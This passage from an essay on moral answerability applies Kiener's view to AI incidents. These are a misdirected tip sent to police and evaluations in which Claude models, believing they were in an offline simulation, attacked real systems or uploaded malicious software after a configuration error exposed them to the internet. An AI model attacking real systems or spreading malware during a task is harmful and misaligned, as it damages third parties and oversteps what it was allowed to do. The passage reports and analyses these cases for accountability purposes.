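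Anthropic says that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. That seems fair for this tip, which the police system flagged as spam and never passed to homicide investigators. The police also say that staff vet every tip before anyone follows it up. But the police provided these safeguards, so the harmless outcome was largely luck on Anthropic's part. On Kiener's view, Anthropic would have had to answer for any harm the tip did, even if Anthropic's instructions had been faultless. The instructions were in fact flawed, so the police had grounds to demand an answer even without a theory of strict answerability.

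Other incidents involved a second company. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes four evaluations, all built by the same outside partner, in which Claude models attacked real systems or uploaded malicious software. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Nobody could read 481 million transcripts, so finding such cases depends on knowing what to search for. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected, but on Kiener's account its partner may also owe them an answer.
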